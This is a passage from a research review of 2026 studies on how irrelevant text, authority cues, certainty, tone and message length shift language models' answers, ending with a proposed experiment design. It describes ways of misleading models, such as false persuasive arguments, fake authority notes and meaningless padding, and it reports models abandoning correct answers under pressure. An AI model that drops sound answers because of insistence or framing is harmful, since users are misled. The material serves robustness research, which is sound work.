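| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | −11.4 |
| 16 that can reason but did not here | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 |
| 5 without a reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | −13.9 |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Comparing different models is weaker evidence for this than switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points both with and without the passage, so the drop caused by the passage stayed the same.

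Exam problems seldom contain useless passages, so a solver has some reason to look for a use for every passage. This could justify a second look at an irrelevant passage but not a wrong answer, since the rest of the problem is enough to solve it. Outsiders can't easily judge how tempting the passages are, because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request to keep them out of training data.

*DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla and found that reasoning models had an advantage. Their scores fell by 14 to 20 points, while the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on one set of problems. The most harmful distractors were quantities that belonged to someone or something else in the story.

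### Unrelated documents and look-alikes

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyBench, a benchmark in which the irrelevant text is a random document, a stranger's chat history, or a distractor that a model wrote to resemble the question. The next table shows scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Problem alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike |
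|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With unrelated text in the conversation, the two strongest models solved about two fewer problems, and the small Qwen model solved about seven fewer.

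Lee and colleagues report a "catastrophic" drop of up to 80 percent across their 11 datasets. The 80 percent drop is for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, and it depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can drag down. This model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores still fell by 45 percent.

Distractors that resembled the question reduced accuracy the most overall. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer, but making distractors longer did not lengthen the reasoning. Lee and colleagues infer that models mistake similar text for useful information. However, some of the similar distractors may have been misleading evidence rather than irrelevant text. The researchers filtered out distractors that helped with a problem, but a passage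 that supports a wrong answer could pass that filter.

Extra text harms performance much less when it is easy to recognise as useless. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) mixed irrelevant rules into a four-step deduction. Most of the open models it tested remained stable with 32 extra rules, and several, including gpt-oss-20b, made no errors with 128. However, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64 extra rules.

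### Meaningless words and individual answers

A stable average can hide changes in both directions. If a model's chance of being right falls from 80 to 60 percent on half of the questions and rises from 60 to 80 percent on the other half, its average accuracy stays at 70 percent.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting 10,000 tokens of made-up words built from random letters before each question. They collected 20 answers per question with this text and 20 without it. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

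| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question, in either direction | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Because answers vary from run to run, the worst-hit questions would show a drop even if the extra text had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance effect from answers given without the extra text and subtracted it from the last two columns.

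Random letters carry no information about the questions, so these changes are a very pure form of conversational momentum. Unlike an anchor, the letters do not shift answers in a predictable direction. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was zero. A model's initial uncertainty partly predicted how much an answer would change, but not whether it would get better or worse.

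Ten tokens were enough to cause some instability, mostly on different questions from those that 10,000 tokens affected. A more natural conversation history of 20 turns, in which GPT-5.4 had answered other questions from the same dataset, caused a larger average change per question than the made-up words did.

Reasoning clearly helped here. A low reasoning setting sharply reduced the instability in GPT-5.4, and telling GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut the drop in its worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's new calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Reasoning may have given no clear protection in Akimitsu's experiment because writing out the steps can prevent arithmetic slips, but a plausible passage can still mislead those steps.

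### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced the effect inside five older open models with up to 8 billion parameters and no chat training. In their main example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". They measured how much the model's raw score for "Berlin" changed, before the model converts that score into a probability.

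| Sentence before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false claim about Munich. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 would lower the log-odds of "Berlin" by 10 decibans. But those scores can change too, so the table does not show exactly how far the belief moved.

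The researchers linked part of the loss to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention from the question to that sentence. They then gave more support to words related to computers and less to the right answer. Most of the lost support came from the question contributing less, and little came from the new sentence directly suppressing the right answer.

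Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten heads per model from attending to the added text. This recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors on four other tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful sentences. The heads that respond to irrelevant text are therefore at least partly separate from those that use evidence.

### A list of rules that survive the evidence

Irrelevant text can also disturb a belief that a model has built over several turns. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a program computes the correct belief after every turn.

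The rule-discovery task is adapted from one by the psychologist Peter Wason. The prompt lists possible rules for triples of numbers, and each turn gives one or more triples, labeled by whether they fit a hidden rule. The model must name every rule that agrees with all the labels so far. In the made-up conversation below, the four possible rules are that the numbers ascend, their product is positive, their sum exceeds 10, and the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

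| Turn | Message | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 9: yes | Ascending, positive product, sum above 10 |
| 2 | −2, 5, 9: yes | Ascending, sum above 10 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 7: yes | Ascending, sum above 10 |
| 4 | Correction to turn 2. −2, 5, 9: no | Positive product |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5: yes. I'm certain the rule is "ascending". | Positive product |

A label has probability 1 under a rule that predicts it and 0 under a rule that does not, so applying Bayes' rule eliminates every rule that a label contradicts. A correction can restore an eliminated rule, as in turn 4, where the positive-product rule returns because the only label that contradicted it was wrong.

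Xu and colleagues define a failed stay as giving a wrong list when the correct list has not changed, as could happen in turn 3. A failed update is giving a wrong list right after a correction, as could happen in turn 4. In a failed isolation, adding a comment like the one in turn 5 changes the model's answer from the correct list to a wrong one.

In a pilot study of 135 rule-discovery cases with such comments, the error rates were 46.7 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.2.

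The main experiments used two smaller Qwen models and added a second task, in which the model lists the faults that could explain readings from an electrical circuit. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model failed at rule discovery.

| Failure | No training | Instructions on tracking evidence | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
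| Failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |

These rates are higher than the chance of an error in a single conversation, because a case counts as failed if any of three runs fails. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the reported rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

A 20 percent chance of failure per run then becomes a reported rate of 49 percent. The 47 percent in the table could reflect a failure rate as low as 19 percent per run, though the per-run rate would be higher if the same cases failed every time.

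A model can also fail a stay case without having had the correct list earlier. Before training, the older Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, failed 97 to 99 percent of cases of every kind. Since it failed both stay and update cases this often, it may have been unable to do the underlying logic, in which case its errors provide little evidence about changes of belief.

Models failed more often when more redundant turns followed the decisive evidence, and when the gap between an error and its correction was longer. Redundant results should not make the task harder, since a model can keep its list unchanged.

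### Rewarding the correct list

The training used reinforcement learning. The reward was the number of rules in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number in either. If the correct list contains only "ascending" and the model lists "ascending" and "sum above 10", the reward is 1/2. This partial credit worked better than rewarding only fully correct lists. For Qwen3.5, the average failure rate over both tasks was 18 percent with partial credit and 31 percent without it.

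Training on either circuits or rule discovery also helped with the other, so the models learned more than the details of one task. Their scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. Failed isolations became much rarer, even though the training included no distracting comments. For Qwen3.5, that result comes from only 43 test cases, of which 36 failed before training on rules and 8 afterwards.

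The comments promote a wrong rule or cast doubt on the right one through praise, confident assertion or time pressure. This makes them more like a user's pushback than a stray remark about detergent. They still carry no evidence within the task, because an opinion cannot make a rule agree with a label that contradicts it. The prompt also includes an instruction not to revise old results without an explicit correction. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore such comments might also ignore a user's good objection.

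They also asked the models to rank all the rules. The untrained model sometimes ranked a surviving rule first and then left it off its list, so the evidence still had some effect on its rankings. Xu and colleagues took the average difference between the internal activity of the trained and untrained models and added it to the untrained model's activity. This reduced the failure rates by 49 to 92 percent on rule discovery and by 13 to 24 percent on circuits. The circuit task is the fairer test because the researchers had tuned the method on the same rule-discovery cases they used to evaluate it.

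### Beliefs after a debate or a long book

BeliefTrack conversations are short, and their questions have exact answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied much longer contexts and questions of opinion. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and asked the question again.

In the debate and persuasion tasks, another model argued the opposite side of a moral dilemma or disagreed about whether to comply with a possibly harmful request. In the reading task, the model read a political or historical text of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In the research task, it searched the web for material about such a text. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

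| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

None of these questions has an agreed answer, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. The persuasion column comes from conversations where the persuader relied on facts and data, which may be good reasons to change a view. The researchers also chose dilemmas and requests that models already disagreed on. The first two columns therefore show that the models' opinions are easy to change, but not that irrelevant features changed them.

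The reading experiments are more relevant to the question of irrelevant text, because nobody in the conversation is trying to persuade the model. After reading, stated opinions generally moved towards the politics of the text. Having the model do research had less effect, and Geng and colleagues point out that the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries.

They also varied the amount of reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, using two conservative and two progressive books. With the conservative books, opinions generally shifted more as the models read more. With the progressive books, opinions usually shifted early or not at all. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. A longer extract also contains more arguments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

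### Masking the most relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues tested whether the shifts depended on passages about the survey questions. They scored every sentence by its similarity in meaning to each question's topic, then replaced the most similar sentences with a redaction marker. In a second version, they showed the model only those sentences. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed with conservative texts.

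| What the model read | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 90.0 | 16.7 |
| Without the 10 most similar sentences | 86.7 | 16.6 |
| Without the 50 most similar | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Without the 200 most similar | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| Only the 10 most similar | 76.7 | 10.0 |
| Only the 50 most similar | 90.0 | 13.3 |
| Only the 200 most similar | 90.0 | 13.3 |

Grok 4's answers changed almost as often without the relevant sentences as with them. With progressive texts, masking 200 sentences raised the rate at which DeepSeek's answers changed from 10.0 to 27.8 percent. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the text rather than from specific information about the topic. If so, much of the change would be conversational momentum.

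The results do not support such a strong conclusion. For Grok 4, 50 relevant sentences alone changed as many answers as the original text did. The relevant sentences were therefore sufficient but not necessary, as would be expected if the book repeated its case many times. Removing them would then have little effect because the remaining text makes the same case, but that would not make them irrelevant.

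Similarity is also a rough guide to relevance. A chapter on why governments should leave markets alone is an argument against a higher minimum wage even if it never mentions wages, but it may score lower than a sentence that mentions the minimum wage without taking a position on it. And masking leaves most of a long book in place. An 80,000-word book with 20 words per sentence has 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 of them removes 5 percent of the text, and the model can still work out the author's general position from the rest.

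The sample was also small. Each figure in the table covers three texts and ten survey topics, or about 30 answers, so DeepSeek's fall from 16.7 to 6.7 percent is a difference of about three answers. This suggests that the relevant sentences had some influence, but chance could easily explain it. Grok 4's 90 percent is far above its 27.2 percent in the full experiment, so these texts and topics were not typical.

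## The same claim made longer, firmer or by someone else

A user can write "It might be the pump", "It's definitely the pump", or "My neighbour repairs these machines and says it's the pump." The diagnosis is the same in all three, but the certainty and the source differ, and those differences can be evidence.

Suppose there are only two possible faults. People who write "definitely" pick the right one 90 percent of the time, and people who write "might be" pick it 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9 for the firm message and 1.5 for the tentative one. If the model initially gives the named fault a probability of 0.30, the firm message should raise it to 0.79 and the tentative one to 0.39.

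Register, or how formal the wording is, usually carries much less information. "The drain pump has failed" and "pump's dead lol" should have the same effect unless people who write formally are right more often about washing machines. People who write carefully may also check more carefully, but that would justify only a small difference.

### A note with replaceable parts

Many studies of authority change the speaker and the wording together. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) builds a short note from separate parts and changes one part at a time. It tests one model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, which answered four-option exam questions after a few sentences of reasoning. The main test used 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary checks. Without a note, the model got 0.9 percent wrong.

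Every misleading note recommended the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Each note was attributed to the session's organiser, a named professor of the subject or another participant. The writer either asserted the answer or called it probable and admitted to being unsure. Some notes also gave a false argument, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

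| Writer of the note | Claim only, before the question | Claim only, after the options | With false argument, before the question | With false argument, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, unsure | 6.1 | 6.6 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Participant, certain | 12.5 | 17.8 | 66.1 | 26.8 |
| Professor, unsure | 8.0 | 13.9 | 70.7 | 30.3 |
| Professor, certain | 23.3 | 45.7 | 89.3 | 78.5 |
| Organiser, unsure | 9.3 | 12.2 | 64.5 | 32.0 |
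| Organiser, certain | 29.3 | 49.9 | 90.0 | 81.9 |

A claim from an unsure participant, placed after the options, raised the error rate from 0.9 to 6.6 percent. A note from a confident organiser, placed before the question and including a false argument, raised it to 90.0 percent.

On average, assertive wording added 16 points to the error rate when the note contained only a claim, and 27 points when it also contained the false argument. Naming an authority instead of a participant added about 10 and 25 points respectively in the same two cases. Ni named either the professor or the organiser as the authority, and their average effects were within two points of each other.

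These averages don't show how the effect of the speaker's role varied with the speaker's certainty. When a bare claim came after the options, an unsure organiser caused 6 points more errors than an unsure participant, while a certain organiser caused 32 points more than a certain participant. An expert who admits to being unsure provides little evidence, and the model seems to have responded accordingly.

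### How much a professor should count

Suppose the model is 99 percent sure of its answer and gives the remaining 1 percent to the option in the note. Suppose also that the professor is right 95 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. The likelihood ratio is

0.95 / (0.05 / 3) = 57

The odds of the professor's option rise from 1 to 99 to 57 to 99, a probability of 0.37, so the model should become much less sure of its answer but keep it. For a participant who is right 60 percent of the time, the odds rise only to 4.5 to 99, a probability of 0.04.

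A large gap between the professor and the participant is therefore reasonable. It is less clear that the model should have followed the professor's bare claim on nearly half of the questions, since it had answered them so consistently without help. The organiser is harder to judge, because people who run a quiz often have the answers and nothing in the prompt ruled this out.

The model's errors after a false argument are harder to excuse because it could check the argument. Averaged over the organiser and the participant, adding the argument before the question raised the error rate from 14 to 67 percent, and adding it after the options raised the rate from 22 to 40 percent. The model usually knew enough to reject the argument, since it almost never chose the wrong option without one.

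Other models may react very differently. Ni cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 percent of this model's right answers but under 1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### The same note in another place

A note's position relative to the question carries no information about the answer, but it affected how much harm the note did. A bare claim did more harm when it came after the options, while a claim with a false argument did more harm when it came before the question.

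Ni repeated the test with an independently written prompt. The argument again caused many more errors when it came before the question (61.5 percent) than after the options (37.4 percent). For the bare claim, the gap between the two positions shrank (12.5 against 15.0 percent), so the evidence that position matters is much stronger for arguments than for bare claims.

Ni does not identify a mechanism. Models process text from left to right, so perhaps only an argument placed first can influence how they process the question and the options.

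Ni also compared placing the note at the top of the user's message with placing it at the end of the system message, where developers put their instructions. Both places come before the question. The note caused slightly fewer errors in the system message, by 3.4 points for a bare claim and 5.6 points with the argument. Experiments that compare a system message before the question with a user's comment after it may therefore be mostly measuring the effect of position.

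### The same solution under another name

A second experiment kept a whole solution fixed and changed only its stated author. Ni used 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time and selected the runs in which its first answer was right. Another participant then recommended a wrong option. The table shows how often the model's final answer was wrong.

| What the model saw before the wrong advice | Claim only | With false argument |
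|---|---|---|
| No earlier solution | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Its correct solution, shown as its own | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| The same solution, shown as another participant's | 1.0% | 16.1% |

The solution protected the right answer about equally well under either name. In contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible answer lost its influence once the prompt attributed it to another model, but their answers were single letters. A full solution contains reasons that the model can reuse whoever wrote them, so its author may matter less. Ni also tried showing only the final answer and attributing it to another participant, but about a fifth of the model's replies hit a length limit, so the test couldn't settle the question.

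Wrong solutions were equally persistent. A note giving only the right answer corrected 80 percent of the model's wrong answers when the model could not see an earlier solution, but only 23 percent when it could see its own wrong solution. Adding a true explanation to the note raised the 23 percent to 71 percent.

### Nineteen ways to misplace a capital

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared a much wider range of wordings. They replaced the true answer in each of 3,462 facts with a false one, such as London as the capital of France, and had a program insert the resulting claims into templates for 19 types of statement. The types fall into four dimensions: grammatical form, evidential basis, certainty and tone.

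The researchers tested 18 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts. After each statement, they asked the model separately whether the true answer and the false answer were correct. A model counted as persuaded only if it answered "No" for the true answer and "Yes" for the false one. They left out facts that a model got wrong without the statement.

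They then ranked the 19 types by how often each one persuaded each model. The table lists the types whose average rank differed significantly from chance.

| Dimension | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Commands to remember the claim, suppositions | Counterfactuals, questions |
| Evidential basis | Appeals to an authority | Reports of someone's belief |
| Certainty | None | Weak certainty ("might be") |
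| Tone | Formal, emotional, as if to a child | None |

Each dimension contains at least one type that made a difference. The ranks do not show how large the differences were, so a type could rank high by persuading every model only slightly more often.

The templates all contain the same false fact, but not all of them assert it. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is a claim about the brother. A counterfactual describes what would be true if something else were different, without asserting that London is the capital. A careful reader would also rank these types, and "might be", low.

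The high rank of suppositions may be reasonable too. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, the model may answer "Yes" for the sake of discussion, without any change in its belief about France.

Tone is the best place to look for conversational momentum. Formal wording made models more likely to agree that London is the capital of France, even though it adds no reason to think so. The comparison is imperfect, because one child-directed example changes more than the tone. It asks where the French king lives and answers that he lives in London. The speaker styles in BayesBench also affect the evidence, since a patient's habit of exaggerating changes what the symptoms mean.

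Larger Llama and Gemma models generally followed the false statements less often. In the Gemma models and the chat versions of Qwen, the gaps between the four dimensions also tended to widen with size. Larger models may therefore be more selective about wording, but wider gaps alone don't show that they are selective for the right reasons.

### Longer messages usually contain more reasons

People who talk more in a group often have more influence over it. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens with models. One model reads answers from five others and makes the final decision. Four of the five try to answer correctly, while the fifth is told to defend a wrong option. The researchers varied the length of that model's justification from one sentence to three paragraphs.

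Longer justifications lowered accuracy on most tasks. On questions about social stereotypes, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed when the text left the answer open but fell by about 10 points when the text gave the answer.

Ko and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to favour the most talkative speaker. But they instructed the fifth model to be persuasive and allowed it to invent sources. A three-paragraph message could include several invented reasons, compared with perhaps one in a single sentence. A model that accepted every reason would therefore follow the longer message more often, even if it had no preference for length.

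The same study varied the style of messages while changing their length by only about five words. Three of the five models defended a wrong answer, stressing their credibility, their logic or the reader's emotions. The smaller Qwen model was no easier to mislead this way than with neutral wording. The larger one lost up to 7 points on stereotype questions when the text left the answer open, but none when the text gave the answer.

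### Length without reasons

Isolating the effect of length requires adding text that contains no argument. Zhang, Ding and colleagues did this in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) with models that answer questions about pictures. They selected 920 questions that all 11 models got right, then wrote messages arguing for a wrong option. In a control test on two models, they replaced each message with neutral text of the same length. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed right after one message.

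| Model | Persuasive text | Neutral text of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 99.2 |

After four neutral messages, the figures were still 95.2 and 97.0 percent, so extra text alone rarely changed an answer in this test. Because the neutral messages contained no wrong claim, the test does not show whether extra text makes a wrong claim more convincing.

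Ni's experiment comes closer to answering that question. In the independently written prompt, some bare claims came with everyday sentences about subjects such as fog and soup, which together were about as long as the false argument. These sentences made the claim less persuasive, lowering the error rate from 12.5 to 5.6 percent when the claim came before the question and from 15.0 to 10.8 percent when it came after the options. With the false argument in their place, the error rates were 61.5 and 37.4 percent, respectively.

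In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with meaningless text. They had a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, which reasons before it writes its message, argue for wrong answers to exam questions that another model had answered correctly. They first sent only the message, then added either the reasoning or a substitute for it. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 adopted the wrong answer.

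| Text added to the persuader's message | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding symbols, same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding symbols were almost as effective as the reasoning, and more padding had a larger effect. The model adopted 47.0 percent of wrong answers with 20 symbols and 67.8 percent with 1,000. This is strong evidence that length can matter even when the added text gives no reasons.

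Repeating the conclusion made little difference when the total length stayed fixed. The model adopted about 73 percent of wrong answers when the conclusion appeared once, surrounded by padding, and nearly the same share when it appeared ten times.

The experiment covers only one pair of small models, and Qwen had to answer immediately with a letter. A model's reasoning normally comes before its message, so the padding probably separated the question from the persuader's claim, and some of the effect could come from that distance instead of from length. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, so any drift towards D would have looked like persuasion. Zhao and colleagues report that swapping the two positions changed the persuasion rates but preserved the pattern across models.

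Longer messages were not consistently more persuasive in these experiments. Irrelevant sentences made a claim less persuasive to a 27-billion-parameter model that reasoned briefly, while meaningless symbols made one more persuasive to a 7-billion-parameter model that did not reason. Either the filler or the model could explain the difference. In the last row of the table, adding another model's reasoning made the message less persuasive than adding nothing, so content can outweigh length.

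### When insistence beats an argument

Sometimes a claim without reasons is more likely to change a model's answer than a full argument. Zhang and colleagues wrote four kinds of message for each picture question. One just insists on the wrong answer, and the other three support it with a logical argument, a claim of expertise or emotional language. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed right after one message.

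| Model | Insistence | Logical argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |

GPT-4o kept about 80 percent of its right answers when given a logical argument but only 26 percent when given mere insistence. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a weaker form of the same pattern, while the other two models in the table were much more vulnerable to arguments.

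A possible explanation is that an argument gives a capable model something to check. If a message describes a bird's folded wings and the picture shows them spread, the model has a reason to reject the whole message. A message that only insists contains no such detail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may also contribute, in which case GPT-4o may have treated the insistent message as an order. Kim and Khashabi likewise found that a blunt correction could change more answers than a reasoned one.

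### Substance and presentation in legal cases

A firm or fluent argument may also be a better one, so substance and presentation are hard to separate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tried to separate them using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so either outcome was defensible. Some models wrote arguments for the two sides, and others decided the cases.

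In one test, the same model argued both sides. One copy received a summary of the arguments from the real case, and the other received only the facts. The two copies should write equally well, so any advantage for the copy with the summary should come mostly from the content of its arguments.

The copy with the real arguments won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges. The advantage was small, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. If the results were independent, all eight would favor that copy by chance 0.4 percent of the time, but they come from only two advocates and a small set of cases. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, perhaps because GPT-5.1, the stronger model, had already generated similar arguments.

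The legal test shows that substance has some influence, but not how much presentation adds. Measuring that would require giving the judges the same legal points in different styles.

How an argument reached the judge sometimes mattered much more than the summary did. Suttle and Lillis had models decide each case from the facts alone, then showed them GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the higher of two reasoning settings, reversed 11 percent of its verdicts when the facts and the argument came in a fresh prompt, and 55 percent when the argument came as a user's reply to its verdict. GPT-5.1, at its higher setting, reversed 17 percent in the fresh prompt and 11 percent after the user's reply.

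## How to build a test that separates information from salience, length and tone

Many experiments that changed a cue, such as length or tone, also changed the evidence. Longer messages contained more reasons, and confident speakers were better sources. An experimenter can avoid this by adding or removing a cue while keeping the strength of the evidence the same. This design works for length, tone and salience, which is how much a claim stands out.

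### Set the weight of the evidence

Suppose a washing machine can have only two faults, a failed pump or a blocked hose, and both are equally common. The instructions at the start of the conversation describe a test light and how often it comes on with each fault. The user then writes, "The test light came on."

| Light comes on with a failed pump | Light comes on with a blocked hose | Likelihood ratio for the pump | Weight in decibans |
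|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 4 | +6 |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 60% | 1/4 | −6 |

The user's message is the same in all three versions, so its length and tone cannot explain differences in the model's responses. The version with zero weight is especially useful because the light gives the model no reason to change its belief. Adding weights such as 3 and 10 would show whether the model's response grows in proportion to the evidence.

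### Add a cue that carries no information

The cue in this example is the sentence "I'm convinced it's the pump." From an ordinary user, this would be weak evidence. Here, software adds it to a random half of the messages, and the model's instructions include this fact, so the cue has a likelihood ratio of 1. The other half contains a sentence of equal length about the shop that sold the machine.

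In half of the cases, the added sentence blames the hose instead of the pump. The experimenter always measures the model's belief in the fault that the sentence names, and measures belief in the same fault in the matching conversation without the cue. Otherwise, a model that tends to blame pumps would seem to be following the user.

The test uses a factorial design, in which every weight of evidence appears both with and without the cue. Three weights and one cue make six kinds of conversation. A second cue would double that to twelve, but it could reveal combined effects like the one Ni found, where a speaker's role mattered much more when the speaker was certain.

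### Fit the equation

The experimenter measures the model's belief before and after the user's message, converts both to log-odds, and fits

change in log-odds = a + b × weight + c × cue + d × (weight × cue)

The cue is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A model that follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and a = c = d = 0. The results below are invented.

| Weight of the evidence | Average change without the cue | Average change with the cue | Correct change |
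|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −6 |
| 0 | +0.4 | +2.4 | 0 |
| +6 | +3.4 | +6.0 | +6 |

Without the cue or any useful evidence, the belief rises by 0.4 decibans, so a = 0.4. This is the effect of everything else about receiving another message and answering again.

Without the cue, the model's belief changes by −2.6 decibans when the evidence is −6 decibans, and by +3.4 when the evidence is +6. The difference is 6 decibans of belief for 12 of evidence, so b = 0.5 and the model updates half as much as it should.

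When the evidence is worthless, adding the cue raises the change from 0.4 to 2.4, so c = 2.0. This is the simplest form of conversational momentum. A belief that started at 0.50 would end at 0.63 with the cue and at 0.52 without it.

With the cue, the same 12 decibans of evidence produce 7.2 decibans of belief change, a slope of 0.6. The difference between the two slopes is d = 0.1, so the cue makes the model slightly more responsive to the evidence, as well as pushing its belief in one direction.

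The model responds too weakly to the light and too strongly to the user. These errors cancel exactly in the cell with both supporting evidence and the cue, so they are visible only in the other cells.

Some cues act mainly through d. If the cue is a second copy of the light reading, a model that counts the reading twice will have d equal to b, because its response to the evidence doubles. The copy would have no effect if the evidence were worthless, so c would be 0. A visible earlier answer can instead weaken the response to evidence. If it reduces the slope from 0.8 to 0.4, then d = −0.4, and the model responds half as strongly to evidence in either direction.

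The ratio c/b expresses the cue's effect in units of evidence. Here it is 2.0/0.5, so the user's insistence moves the model as much as 4 decibans of real evidence would. Li and colleagues use a similar ratio to measure how many coin flips a belief is worth. The ratio stays correct even if all of the model's log-odds are too extreme by the same factor.

### Keep everything else the same

The sentence about the shop controls for length. Li and colleagues used a similar control after altering the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models to change their predictions about a coin. Sixteen new flips largely undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. The models therefore responded to the evidence in the flips, not just to the extra text.

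A neutral control can also show whether the content of an instruction matters. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked models to predict a curve from very few points. When the models predicted one location at a time, a warning that many curves could fit the points changed their predictions substantially, while an unrelated warning changed them little.

A test of tone needs several paraphrases of each message in each tone, because a single pair may differ by accident in other ways. People who do not know the purpose of the test should judge whether both versions make the same claims with the same certainty. A pair that fails this check differs in evidence as well as tone. Comparing the model's responses to paraphrases in the same tone also gives a baseline for how much rewording alone affects the model.

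The experimenter should also shuffle the order of the evidence, the cue and the two faults, so that the cue does not always come last or favour the first option. A dated report should keep its date when it is moved.

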